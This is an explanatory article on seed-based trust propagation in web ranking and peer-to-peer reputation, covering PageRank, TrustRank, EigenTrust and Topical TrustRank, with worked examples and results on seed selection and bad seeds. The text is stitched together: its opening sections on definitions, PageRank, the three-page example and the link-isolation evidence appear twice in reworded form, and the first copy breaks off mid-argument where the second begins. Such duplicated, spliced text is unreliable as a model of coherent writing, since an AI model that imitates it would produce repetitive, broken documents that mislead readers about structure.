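# Seed-based trust propagation in web ranking and reputation systems

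## Judging many items from a few that people have checked

Seed-based trust propagation is a method for estimating which members of a large network deserve trust when people have checked only a few of them. The members that people have checked and found good are called seeds. A computer gives the seeds some initial trust and passes it along the network's connections, so a member nobody has checked can still earn a score from others that link to it or rate it well. Researchers developed the method around 2000, mainly for web search, where spammers build pages to trick the ranking program, and for peer-to-peer file sharing, where strangers may offer each other fake files.

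Human checking covers very little of such a network. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) worked with 31,003,946 web sites from the index of the search engine AltaVista. The first author spent weeks checking candidate sites, because judging each one meant looking at many of its pages and at the sites it linked to. The team kept 178 of the 1,250 candidates as seeds, about one for every 174,000 sites. Coverage is still low in *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025), whose monthly maps of the web contain 45 to 51 million domains (registered site names, such as example.org) and over a billion links. Its expert credibility scores come from one of the largest collections available, which covers 11,520 domains, roughly one for every 4,000 on the map.

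### Nodes, links and the human check

A node is anything one wants to judge, such as a page, a whole site, a user account or a statement. A link runs from the node that gives an endorsement to the node that receives it. On the web a link is a hyperlink, and in a file-sharing network it is one user's good rating of another. Gyöngyi and colleagues drop links from a page to itself and merge repeated links from one page to another, so nobody gains by repeating an endorsement.

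"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" represents the human check as a function O, called the oracle, which is a computer science term for a procedure whose answers are taken as correct. O(p) is 1 if the checker finds page p good and 0 if the checker finds it bad. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification. A cluster of sites that link to each other heavily may reflect a useful relationship or a scheme to raise everyone's rank, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Most people agree on blatant cases, such as a page stuffed with invisible text. Still, the method takes the checker's verdicts as given, so a wrong verdict on a seed spreads along with the right ones.

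Gyöngyi and colleagues use "seed" for every page they send to the checker, including those that turn out bad. In a narrower sense, "seed" means a page that passes the check, and only these pages give out trust.

### PageRank, and the change that makes it start from seeds

The mathematics comes from PageRank, the ranking method that Brin and Page (1998) described for their new search engine, Google, in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*. PageRank models a surfer who wanders the web at random. In the version that Gleich (2014) gives in *PageRank Beyond the Web*, the surfer clicks a randomly chosen link on the current page with probability α. Otherwise, with probability 1−α, the surfer jumps to a page picked from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time that the surfer spends on it in the long run. Brin and Page usually set α, called the damping factor,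 to 0.85, which gives between five and six clicks on average before a jump.

For a web of N pages, the score r of page p is

r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1−α)/N

where the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of links on q. A page with two links passes half of its score, times α, along each of them.

The last term is the weak spot. It gives every page the same small allowance, whoever made it and for whatever purpose. An attacker can therefore create a huge number of pages, collect the allowance on each, and point them all at one target, as Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, observes. The seed-based version removes the allowance from every page except the seeds. The surfer still clicks links with probability α, but each jump now lands on a seed. Such a jump is a restart, and the whole process is a random walk with restart. In matrix form it reads

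t = αTt + (1−α)d

with these symbols:

- t is the list of trust scores, one for each node, adding up to 1.
- T is the table of links. Its entry for the pair (p, q) is 1/ω(q) if q links to p, and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by T moves each node's trust forward along its links in equal parts.
- d is the list of restart probabilities. It is 0 for every node that is not a seed, and with equal treatment it is 1/178 for each of 178 seeds. (Brin and Page use the letter d for the damping factor, which is a different thing.)
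- α is the share of trust that moves on at each step, and the remaining 1−α returns to the seeds.

Gleich shows that although t appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution for any α between 0 and 1, and repeated substitution finds it. The method starts with all the trust on the seeds, computes the right-hand side, substitutes the result for t, and repeats. After k rounds, the errors across all nodes add up to at most 2α^k, so with α at 0.85, fifty rounds bring the total below 0.001.

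A page with no outgoing links leaves the surfer stuck. The algorithm can either send the surfer back to a seed or let that share of trust disappear. Gleich proves that both methods give the same scores once the scores are rescaled to add up to 1.

### Three pages worked by hand

Take three pages. A is the only seed, B is a good page that nobody has checked, and C is spam. A links to B. B links to A and also, by mistake, to C. C links to A. With α at 0.85 the matrix equation becomes three ordinary ones:

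t(A) = 0.85 × (t(B)/2 + t(C)) + 0.15

t(B) = 0.85 × t(A)

t(C) = 0.85 × t(B)/2

The second equation makes B's score 0.85 times A's, and the third then makes C's 0.361 times A's. Substituting both into the first gives t(A) = 0.668 × t(A) + 0.15, so t(A) is 0.15/0.332, or about 0.45. B's score is then about 0.38, and C's is about 0.16.

| Page | PageRank (jumps land anywhere) | Trust score (restarts at A) | Trust score if B drops its link to C |
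|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| B, good, unchecked | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| C, spam | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 |

Moving the restarts to A helps only a little while B still carelessly links to C. If B removes that link, C's score falls to zero, even though C still links to the seed. Ordinary PageRank would still give C 0.05, its third of the allowance. So the method's success depends almost entirely on how often good pages link carelessly, as B did.

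### Do good pages link to bad ones?

Gyöngyi and colleagues assume that good pages seldom link to bad ones, and call this the approximate isolation of the good set. They reason that spammers build pages to mislead search engines and offer readers little, so people who write good pages have little reason to link to them. Most of the exceptions they list are spammers' tricks. A spammer may post links on an unmoderated message board, so that a good site links to spam, or set up a "honey pot", a set of pages that offers something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but also contains hidden links to the spam.

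There is some direct evidence, though it concerns misinformation, not spam. Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers*, collected the links on 874 domains that public lists name as sources of misinformation and on 888 popular domains that they had checked by hand. Of the 9,637 links from the popular domains, 60 (0.62%) led to a misinformation domain, compared with 1,404 of the 7,844 links (17.90%) from the misinformation domains. When the team followed the links one level deeper, the gap narrowed to 1.03% against 9.27%.

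I would not read 0.62% as the rate at which good sites link to bad ones, however tempting that is.

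## Judging many items from a few that people have checked

Seed-based trust propagation is a method for estimating which members of a large network deserve trust when people have checked only a few of them. The members that people have checked and found good are called seeds. A computer gives the seeds some initial trust and passes it along the network's connections, so an unchecked member can still earn a score from members that link to it or rate it well. Researchers developed the method between 1998 and 2004, mainly for web search, where spammers build pages to trick the ranking program, and for peer-to-peer file sharing, where strangers may offer fake files.

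People check very little of such a network. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) worked with 31,003,946 web sites from the index of the search engine AltaVista. Gyöngyi did the checking, which took weeks because judging one site meant looking at many of its pages and at the sites it linked to. Out of 1,250 candidates, they kept 178 seeds, or about one for every 174,000 sites. Coverage is still small in more recent work. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) built monthly maps of the web, each with 45 to 51 million domains (a domain is a site's registered name, such as example.org) and over a billion links. For expert credibility scores, they used one of the largest collections available, which covers 11,520 domains, roughly one for every 4,000 on the map.

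### Nodes, links and the human check

A node is anything to be judged, such as a page, a whole site, a user account or a statement. A link runs from the node that gives an endorsement to the node that receives it. On the web a link is a hyperlink, and in a file-sharing network it is one user's good rating of another. Gyöngyi and colleagues merge repeated links between the same two pages into one, so nobody gains by repeating an endorsement, and they drop links from a page to itself.

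They write the human check as a function O, which they call the oracle, a computer science term for a procedure whose answers are assumed to be correct. O(p) is 1 if the checker finds page p good and 0 if the checker finds it bad. This is a simplification, and they admit that judging spam is subjective. Sites that link to each other heavily may have a useful relationship or may be trying to raise their ranks, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Most people do agree on the blatant cases, such as a page stuffed with invisible text. The method still treats the checker's verdicts as correct, so trust spreads just as far from a wrongly approved seed as from a good one.

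Gyöngyi and colleagues use "seed" for every page they send to the checker, including those that turn out to be bad. Only the pages that pass give out trust, and the narrower sense of "seed" refers to these pages.

### PageRank, and the change that makes it start from seeds

The mathematics comes from PageRank, the ranking method that Brin and Page (1998) described for the Google search engine in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*. *PageRank Beyond the Web* (Gleich, 2014) explains it through a surfer who moves around the web at random. At each page, the surfer follows a randomly chosen link with probability α, or jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web with probability 1−α. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it in the long run. Brin and Page usually set α, called the damping factor, to 0.85, which gives an average of between five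 and six clicks before a jump.

For a web of N pages, the score r of page p is

r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1−α)/N

where the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of links on q. A page with two links passes half of its score, times α, along each of them.

The last term is the weak spot. It gives every page the same small allowance, whoever made it and for whatever purpose. An attacker can therefore create a huge number of pages, collect the allowance on each, and point them all at one target, as Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, observes. The seed-based version removes the allowance from every page except the seeds. The surfer still clicks links with probability α, but each jump now lands on a seed. Such a jump is a restart, and the whole process is a random walk with restart. In matrix form it reads

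t = αTt + (1−α)d

with these symbols:

- t is the list of trust scores, one for each node, adding up to 1.
- T is the table of links. Its entry for the pair (p, q) is 1/ω(q) if q links to p, and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by T moves each node's trust forward along its links in equal parts.
- d is the list of restart probabilities. It is 0 for every node that is not a seed, and with equal treatment it is 1/178 for each of 178 seeds. (Brin and Page use the letter d for the damping factor, which is a different thing.)
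- α is the share of trust that moves on at each step, and the remaining 1−α returns to the seeds.

Although t appears on both sides of the equation, Gleich shows that there is exactly one solution for any α between 0 and 1, and that iteration finds it. The iteration starts with all the trust on the seeds, computes the right-hand side, substitutes the result for t, and repeats. After k rounds, the total error across all nodes is at most 2α^k, so with α = 0.85, fifty rounds bring it below 0.001.

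The surfer gets stuck on a page with no outgoing links. The algorithm can either send the surfer back to a seed or drop the trust that the page would have passed on. Gleich proves that both methods give the same scores once the scores are rescaled to add up to 1.

### Three pages worked by hand

Take three pages. A is the only seed, B is a good page that nobody has checked, and C is spam. A links to B. B links to A and also, by mistake, to C. C links to A. With α at 0.85 the matrix equation becomes three ordinary ones:

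t(A) = 0.85 × (t(B)/2 + t(C)) + 0.15

t(B) = 0.85 × t(A)

t(C) = 0.85 × t(B)/2

The second equation gives t(B) = 0.85 × t(A), and substituting that into the third gives t(C) = 0.361 × t(A). Substituting both into the first gives t(A) = 0.668 × t(A) + 0.15, so t(A) is 0.15/0.332, or about 0.45. B's score is therefore about 0.38 and C's about 0.16.

| Page | PageRank (jumps land anywhere) | Trust score (restarts at A) | Trust score if B drops its link to C |
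|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| B, good, unchecked | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| C, spam | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 |

Moving the restarts to A helps only a little while B still carelessly links to C. Once B removes that link, C's score falls to zero, even though C links to the seed. Ordinary PageRank would still give C 0.05, its third of the allowance. The benefit of moving the restarts therefore depends heavily on how often good pages make the same mistake as B.

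### Do good pages link to bad ones?

Gyöngyi and colleagues assume that good pages seldom link to spam, and call this the approximate isolation of the good set. They reason that spam pages are built to mislead search engines and offer readers little, so people who write good pages have little reason to link to them. They also describe how spammers can get such links by trickery. A spammer can post links to spam on a good site's unmoderated message board, or set up a "honey pot", a set of pages that attracts links with something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but also contains hidden links to the spam.

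There is some direct evidence, though it concerns misinformation and not spam. In *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers*, Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues (2021) collected the links on 874 domains from public lists of misinformation sources and on 888 popular domains that they had checked by hand. Of 9,637 links from the popular domains, 60 (0.62%) led to a misinformation domain, compared with 1,404 of 7,844 links (17.90%) from the misinformation domains. When the team followed the links one level deeper, the gap narrowed to 1.03% against 9.27%.

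The 0.62% figure is probably too low. About 86% of the popular domains' links went to domains on neither list, and some of those may well be bad. Of the 1,356 links to listed domains, 60 (4.4%) went to misinformation. The popular domains also came from the top of a traffic ranking, and smaller sites may link less carefully. The argument from motive is also weaker for misinformation than for spam, because people usually link to spam by mistake but may link to a dubious news story because they like it. For example, one of the 60 links ran from the Drudge Report, which the study counts as an ordinary news site, to Breitbart, and the Drudge Report need not have been tricked into linking there.

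Approximate isolation does not hold in reverse. Bad pages link freely to good ones, either to stock a honey pot or to profit from ranking methods that reward pages for linking to good sources. In the data of Sehgal and colleagues, 4.37% of the misinformation domains' links went to the popular domains, seven times the rate in the other direction. *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation* (2022), which uses data on 7,831 domains, reports that disinformation sites and ordinary sites link to ordinary sites about equally often. A page's links to respectable pages are therefore poor evidence that it is respectable itself. Levien notes that an attacker can create any number of links from bad nodes to good ones, but has to get someone else to provide links from good nodes to bad ones. Trust therefore has to move only forward along links, from the endorser to the endorsed.

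When approximate isolation holds, the random walk helps separate good sites from spam. Gleich describes how, if the restarts fall in a region of the network with few connections to the rest, scores stay high inside the region and close to zero elsewhere. This is useful if the rest is spam, but good sites that the seeds' neighbours rarely link to, such as sites in another language, would also score close to zero, so the scores can't be used to distinguish them from spam.

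### What a trust score can mean

Gyöngyi and colleagues set out three things one might want from a score T(p), each less demanding in its own way.

"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" describes an ideal trust score, T(p), as the probability that a checker would find page p good. If a checker reviewed a hundred pages that all scored 0.7, about seventy should pass. The paper considers this very hard to achieve in practice.

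A weaker goal is for the scores to order pages by how likely they are to be good. This is enough for ranking search results.

One could instead require only a threshold δ such that any page scoring above it is good. A score below δ would not show whether a page is good or bad. Read strictly, the paper's formula implies that every page below δ is bad, but its explanation does not make that claim. A threshold is enough to list safe pages, but not necessarily to rank them.

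The scores from the random walk are not probabilities that a page is good. They add up to 1 over the whole network, so with 31 million sites the average is about 0.00000003, however honest the sites are. In the three-page example, even the seed, which a person has checked, scores only 0.45. It is more reasonable to hope that good pages will score higher than bad ones, but this can fail too. Suppose we add a fourth page, D, which is good but has no links pointing to it. D scores 0, below the spam page C at 0.16. A threshold of 0.3 still works here, because only A and B pass, both are good, and we leave C and D unjudged. A low trust score may mean that a page is bad, or just that no trusted page links to it.

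### From chosen restarts to TrustRank

In 1998 Brin and Page noted that the surfer's jumps could go to a single page or a group of pages, and thought this could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". That was too hopeful, as B's link to C suggests. In November 1999 Levien launched Advogato, a discussion site for free-software developers, which used a fixed seed and a different calculation. He later pointed out that its seed plays the same part as PageRank's choice of restarts. For the web, he advised picking a small set of known good sites by hand and letting the walks cover the rest. Jeh and Widom (2003), in *Scaling Personalized Web Search*, sent the surfer back to a user's preferred pages, such as bookmarks. The equation is the same as for trust, but the restart pages reflect a reader's taste and nobody has vetted them. In the same year Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina,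 in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied restarts to ratings between file sharers, using a few "pre-trusted" users, such as the network's designers, as seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues introduced TrustRank in 2004. They credit the original PageRank report with the idea of biasing PageRank against spam, and they added a formal statement of the problem, a procedure for choosing seeds and a test on real sites.

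The idea is still in use. In February 2025 the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim described PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source" that feeds into Google's quality score, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit in the antitrust case over Google's search business. Researchers have also extended the idea from spam to unreliable news. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024), for example, treats TrustRank as PageRank that restarts from reliable domains. Links also still carry information about credibility. Kondrup and colleagues trained a neural network on the link structure alone, and it classified domains as credible or not credible with 68.9% accuracy on their map for December 2024, against 53.0% for giving every domain the same answer. Adding page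 text raised the accuracy to 83.6%. Their network learned from a large set of good and bad examples, most of them from lists of phishing sites, so the result is weak evidence of how well a few hundred good seeds would work on their own.

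## Choosing and checking the seeds

Trust enters the network only at the seeds, so the choice of seeds determines which sites can receive it. Gyöngyi and colleagues could check only a tiny fraction of the web, so they needed a way to rank candidate seeds before checking them.

### Which pages to check first

A page with many links can pass trust to many others, and a page that links to several such pages reaches further still. Gyöngyi and colleagues measure this by reversing every link and running PageRank on the reversed web. They call the result inverse PageRank. The score s of page p is

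s(p) = α · Σ s(q)/ι(q) + (1−α)/N

where the sum runs over every page q that p links to, and ι(q) is the number of pages that link to q. A page scores high if it links to many pages that themselves lead on to many others. It earns less for linking to a page that many others already link to.

Seeds can also be chosen by checking the pages with the highest ordinary PageRank first. People rarely look past the first results of a search, so spam near the top does more harm than spam further down. Pages with high PageRank also tend to link to one another, so trust from such seeds would mostly reach pages that are likely to appear near the top. This approach identifies fewer good pages than inverse PageRank, but they are the ones that searchers see. The team compared the two methods on artificial webs, found inverse PageRank slightly better at picking useful seeds, and used only that method on the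 real web.

Inverse PageRank is easier to manipulate than ordinary PageRank. A page's owner can raise its inverse PageRank without anyone's help by adding outgoing links, whereas a high PageRank requires links from other pages.

### Why the widest reach is hard to find

Inverse PageRank rates each page separately, so two pages that lead to the same pages can both rank highest. In a seven-page example from Gyöngyi and colleagues, pages 1 and 2 each link to pages 4, 5 and 6, and page 3 links only to page 7. With α at 0.85, pages 1 and 2 score 0.05 and page 3 scores 0.04. Someone with time to check two pages would therefore pick pages 1 and 2, which lead to the same three pages, even though pages 1 and 3 would lead to four.

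Choosing the best set as a whole instead is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no fast method can always do it. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, prove this hardness for a marketing problem in which a company gives free samples to k people so that word of mouth will reach as many others as possible. Their proof also covers the case where every link is certain to pass the message on, which is the same problem as choosing k seeds that can reach the most pages.

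The proof starts from set cover, the problem of deciding whether some k sets from a given list together contain every item. If each set and each item has its own page, and each set's page links to the pages of its items, then k seeds can reach every item's page exactly when k sets cover all the items. A fast method for always finding the best seeds would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method for set cover exists.

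The greedy method gives a good approximation. It picks the node with the widest reach, then repeatedly adds the node that most extends the reach of those already chosen. Kempe and colleagues show that it always achieves at least about 63% of the best possible reach. They also tested it on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In one of their models of influence, the greedy method reached about 18% more physicists than choosing those with the most links, and over 40% more than choosing the most central ones. The central physicists tended to cluster together, so most of them added little to what the first few had reached.

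A greedy choice of seeds would have a further problem, because a candidate may fail the check and its reach is then lost. Gyöngyi and colleagues suggest choosing candidates in rounds, so that earlier verdicts can guide later picks, but they leave this to future work. They also point out that the widest reach may not be the best aim. A seed that reaches fewer pages can provide stronger evidence about them. For example, if trust splits equally among links and nothing returns to the seeds, page 1 as the only seed would give a third of its trust to each of three pages, while page 3 as the only seed would give all of its trust to page 7.

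### From 25,000 candidates to 178 seeds

For the AltaVista data, Gyöngyi and colleagues computed inverse PageRank for all 31 million sites and kept the top 25,000. Many of the highest-scoring sites were spam, mainly because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of web sites compiled by human editors. They did this, for example, to stock a honey pot. A copy of the catalogue links to a huge number of sites, which gives it a high inverse PageRank.

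To remove this spam quickly, the team dropped every site that no major web directory listed. About 7,900 sites remained, and a sample of the dropped sites contained very few reputable ones. The seeds therefore depend on the judgement of the directories' editors, who had already chosen which sites to list, as well as the team's own.

Gyöngyi then examined the top 1,250 of the remaining sites by hand and accepted 178, or 14%. A site had to be free of spam and have a clearly identifiable authority in control of its contents, such as a government body, a university or a company. The team added the second condition because it considered such sites less likely to deteriorate soon. The paper does not report how many of the 1,072 rejected sites were spam and how many only lacked such an authority.

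Strict checks make sense because a good site that is rejected can still gain trust through links from trusted sites, whereas a bad site that is accepted spreads trust at every restart. The drawback is that strictness leaves only institutions as seeds, and they may seldom link to good sites run by hobbyists or small groups.

Kamvar and colleagues dealt with the same risk in file sharing by using very few pre-trusted peers (members of the network). They reason that a network's designers and earliest users have less motive to destroy what they built. This judges people's motives, whereas TrustRank's checker looked at a site's contents. They warn that pre-trusted peers must not belong to a malicious collective, a group whose members rate each other highly and everyone else poorly. They leave how best to choose seeds to later research. The pre-trusted peers can also stay anonymous, which should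 make it harder for an attacker to single them out.

Kamvar and colleagues' standard simulation has three pre-trusted peers in a network of 105, or one in 35, a far larger share than TrustRank's. They report that their conclusions also held in some larger networks, but their main results come from networks with a high proportion of seeds.

### How many seeds

A small set of seeds distorts the ranking even when every seed is good, because each of n seeds receives a score of (1−α)/n from restarts alone, regardless of its inbound links. With 50 seeds and α at 0.85, this is 0.003, about a thousand times the average score in a network of 358,245 sites.

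Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Larger is Better*, measured the effect on a network of that size, most of it Chinese. They ran TrustRank four times for each number of seeds, choosing the seeds at random. With 100 seeds, the seeds themselves took an average of 95.5 of the top 100 places. That average fell to 49 with 800 seeds and 15 with 3,200, but rose to 33.5 with 12,800. They suggest choosing n large enough that (1−α)/n falls below the score of a site well down the list. For someone who cares about the top 100 results, they use the site in 1,000th place, which had a score of about 0.00004. Dividing 0.15 by 0.00004 gives 3,750 seeds.

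Few teams can check 3,750 sites by hand, and Jiang and colleagues add that a hand-picked set is awkward to refresh as the web and spammers' tricks change. They therefore tried using every .gov and .edu site as a seed. To compare this set with a small hand-picked one, they sorted sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score, so the top buckets contain few sites and the bottom ones very many. They then measured how many buckets a site dropped when TrustRank replaced PageRank. Spam sites dropped further with the large set, by more than 5.8 buckets on average, while highly ranked good sites moved little with either set.

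The title "Larger is Better" goes somewhat beyond this evidence. The two seed sets differed in kind as well as size, since the large one contained only government and educational sites. Selecting seeds this way applied something like TrustRank's rule about identifiable authorities to a whole class of sites at once, which may explain part of the improvement.

Another approach is to have a program enlarge a small, checked seed set. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic seed set expansion for trust propagation based anti-spam algorithms*, add a page to the seeds when enough trustworthy pages link to it. They argue that with a suitable minimum number of links, the chance of adding a spam page is almost zero, and they report that the enlarged set significantly improved TrustRank on a collection of British web sites. Their argument is strongest when good pages link to spam independently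 of one another. A successful honey pot would attract mistaken links from many good pages, and the program could then add it to the seeds.

Some recent systems use starting points that are not seeds in the strict sense, because they are not checked for trustworthiness. Karma3 Labs' *Profile Ranking Algorithms* describes a ranking of profiles on the social network Farcaster that starts from more than 70 influencers and VIPs. Open Source Observer, which ranks software projects to distribute funding, gives programming tools their initial trust according to signals such as stars and copies on the code-hosting site GitHub. The resulting scores measure closeness to what is already popular, and anyone who can inflate the popularity figures can create a starting point.

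### Spreading the seeds over topics

Even a large set of good seeds can be lopsided. Wu, Goel and Davison (2006), in *Topical TrustRank*, show how, using a theorem that Jeh and Widom had proved. Suppose the n seeds fall into topics, with n₁ seeds on the first topic, n₂ on the second, and so on. Let t₁ be the list of trust scores when only the first topic's seeds count, and define t₂ and the rest in the same way. The ordinary trust scores are then the weighted average

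t = (n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + …)/n

A topic with 90 of 100 seeds thus supplies 90% of the trust. If a spammer tricks the owner of a page about that topic into linking to spam, the spam can outrank good pages on a topic with few seeds. Wu and colleagues suspect that this happens often, because popular topics have more seeds and attract more spammers.

Their remedy, Topical TrustRank, computes t₁, t₂ and the others separately and adds them with equal weight. They illustrate it on a network of eight pages with one seed on one topic and two on another. One page is one link away from the lone seed, and a second page is two links away from all three seeds. Ordinary TrustRank gives the nearer page 0.060 and the farther one 0.085. Topical TrustRank reverses the order, giving the nearer page 0.173 and the farther one 0.152. They prefer this order because confidence in a page should fall with its distance from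 the seeds.

The method was tested on about 350,000 Swiss sites, using 20,005 seeds that a web directory had sorted into 20 topics. A Swiss search engine supplied a list of 3,589 sites that it had identified as spam. The table shows how many of these sites were in the top ten of the 20 buckets.

| Method | Known spam sites in the top ten buckets |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Seeds split at random, average of ten trials | 54.9 |
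| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with all refinements | 33 |

The ten random splits had groups of the same sizes as the topics. Their results ranged from 46 to 74, all worse than the split by topic, which suggests that the topics themselves matter. The refined version used 326 narrower topics and kept only the better-scoring half of the seeds in each. It also gave more weight to seeds with high PageRank, and to topics whose seeds had high PageRank on average. It left 43.1% fewer spam sites in the top ten buckets than TrustRank.

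That percentage is 25 of 3,589 sites. Over the whole list, the two methods performed nearly the same: TrustRank moved the average spam site down by 1.26 buckets and Topical TrustRank by 1.29. Topical TrustRank's benefit is near the top of the ranking, where spam does the most harm.

In a second network, with 65 million pages, Wu and colleagues hand-checked samples of the pages that each method ranked lower than PageRank did. Spam made up 30 of 148 pages for TrustRank and 50 of 164 for Topical TrustRank. Topical TrustRank was more accurate, but most of the pages in both samples were not spam. Although the network had 194,000 seed pages from the Open Directory, about 80% of its pages could not be reached from any of them.

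Equal weights also lift spam that sits close to the seeds of a small topic, a drawback the authors acknowledge. *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack* (Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar bias in file-sharing networks, where EigenTrust ranks peers close to the pre-trusted ones above those further away. It proposes that each user choose trusted peers from their own social network. This removes the need for one set of seeds that suits everybody, but each user's scores then depend on how well that user chooses.

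### When a seed goes bad

A seed can turn bad after it has been checked. The owner may sell the site or let the domain name lapse, in which case a spammer can register it and inherit its links and seed status. Even if the site doesn't change hands, spammers may fill a neglected message board with links, or someone may break in and take control. Other seeds are bad from the start. Wu and colleagues found 95 known spam sites among their Swiss seeds. They note that directory editors may not be experts at detecting spam, or may list a spam page because its content is useful.

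They considered 20,005 seeds too many to check by hand, so they tried two automatic filters. Keeping only the seeds with high PageRank raised the number of spam sites in the top ten buckets from 42 to 54. Keeping the half of each topic's seeds with the highest trust scores left the number at 42 and pushed spam down only slightly further overall.

The equation shows how much harm one bad seed can do. If each seed counts as a topic of its own, the weighted average becomes

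t = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)/n

where tᵢ is now the list of scores when seed i is the only seed. Each list adds up to 1, so a bad seed b controls the starting point of 1/n of all the trust in the network. If b links only to spam pages that never link to anything outside their group, the spammer keeps all of it.

Suppose b is one of TrustRank's 178 seeds and links only to a target page, which links only back to b. A and B were linked in the same way in the three-page example after B dropped its link to C, and B scored 0.46. The target therefore receives 0.46/178, or 0.26%, of all the trust, which is about 80,000 times the average score in a network of 31 million sites.

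Adding seeds reduces the influence of each bad one, but not the total harm if the checks are equally reliable. With equal weights, the share of trust that starts at bad seeds equals the share of seeds that are bad. The 95 spam sites made up 0.47% of the Swiss seeds. A single bad site among TrustRank's 178 seeds would have held 0.56% of the starting trust, more than all 95 Swiss spam sites together.

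Using more seeds makes it more likely that at least one is bad. If each seed independently had a 0.47% chance of being bad, three seeds would all be good 98.6% of the time, and 178 seeds only 43% of the time. This supports the choice of very few seeds in EigenTrust, but if one of three is bad, a third of all restarts land on it. Splitting seeds by topic also concentrates the risk. With 20 equally weighted topics, each seed in a 50-seed topic receives a thousandth of the trust, about 20 times as much as it would if all 20,005 Swiss seeds counted equally.

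Removing a bad seed b from a set of n seeds gives exactly the scores the network would have had if b had never been a seed. The new scores are (nt − t_b)/(n−1), where t is the current scores and t_b is the scores with b as the only seed. The harm therefore depends on how long b goes unnoticed, but TrustRank, EigenTrust and Topical TrustRank all lack a schedule for rechecking the seeds.

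## Spreading trust along web links: TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues gave the name TrustRank to their whole procedure, from picking candidate seeds to scoring every page. It has five steps:

1. Compute every page's inverse PageRank.
2. Sort the pages by that score.
3. Have a person check the top L pages, where L is as many as the person has time for. Give a 1 to each page that passes and a 0 to every other page.
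4. Divide these numbers by their total, so that they add up to 1. The result is d, the list of restart probabilities.
5. Set t equal to d, then replace t with αTt + (1−α)d a fixed number of times. The final t contains the trust scores.

The team set α to 0.85 and ran the last step 20 times. The total error after k rounds is at most 2α^k, or about 0.08 after 20. That would be far too much for exact scores, but a ranking depends only on their order, and 20 rounds were enough to settle the order of the sites in the team's tests with inverse PageRank. Stopping there also means a page more than 20 links from every seed receives no trust.

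Gyöngyi and colleagues divide a page's trust among its links, which they call trust splitting. They reason that someone who puts only a few links on a page has usually chosen them carefully, whereas a page with hundreds of links probably has some bad ones.

### A seven-page example

Gyöngyi and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on seven pages. Pages 1 to 4 are good, pages 5 to 7 are bad, and page 4 links to page 5. A person has time to check three pages. Inverse PageRank ranks pages 2, 4 and 5 highest, with scores of 0.13, 0.10 and 0.09. Only pages 2 and 4 pass the check, so each gets half of the restarts.

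| Page | Kind | Links to | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | good, seed | 3 and 4 | 0.18 |
| 3 | good | 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | good, seed | 5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | bad, failed the check | 6 and 7 | 0.13 |
| 6 | bad | 3 | 0.05 |
| 7 | bad | nothing | 0.05 |

The scores add up to only about 0.7 because page 7 has no outgoing links, and this version of the algorithm drops the trust that page 7 would otherwise pass on. The two seeds score highest. Page 2 scores higher than page 4 because it also receives trust from page 3.

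One of the ranking's two faults is that bad page 5 outranks good page 3. Page 4 links only to page 5, so the trust it passes on is not split, and page 5 receives 0.85 × 0.151, or 0.128. Page 3 receives half of what page 2 passes on, which is 0.85 × 0.179/2, or 0.076, plus 0.046 from bad page 6, for a total of about 0.12. More than a third of page 3's trust has passed through spam. If page 6 did not link to it, page 3 would score 0.05, against 0.11 for page 5.

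A single extra link would reverse the order. If page 4 also linked to page 3, it would split its trust between pages 3 and 5, which would then score 0.22 and 0.08, respectively.

The person in this example has already checked page 5 and found it bad. TrustRank uses that result only to exclude page 5 from restarts, so trust still flows into it from page 4 and on to pages 6 and 7. In practice, a search engine would drop page 5 from its index, which would leave pages 6 and 7 with no trust. Later methods make more use of such results.

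The other fault is that page 1, a good page, scores zero because nothing links to it, as happened with page D in the earlier example. Page 1 was next on the list of candidates, so it would have become a seed if the person had had time to check a fourth page.

### Three ways to measure the result

Pairwise orderedness is the share of all page pairs that are not misordered. A pair is misordered if a bad page scores at least as high as a good one. Seven pages make 21 pairs, and TrustRank misorders four of them: page 1 with each of the three bad pages, and page 3 with page 5. Its pairwise orderedness is therefore 17/21, or 0.81.

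A method that ignores the links does just as well here. The ignorant trust function, which Gyöngyi and colleagues use as a baseline, gives 1 to the two pages that passed the check, 0 to the page that failed, and ½ to the four unchecked pages. Pages 1 and 3 then tie with pages 6 and 7, which again makes four wrong pairs. The example explains how TrustRank works but is not evidence that it is worth using.

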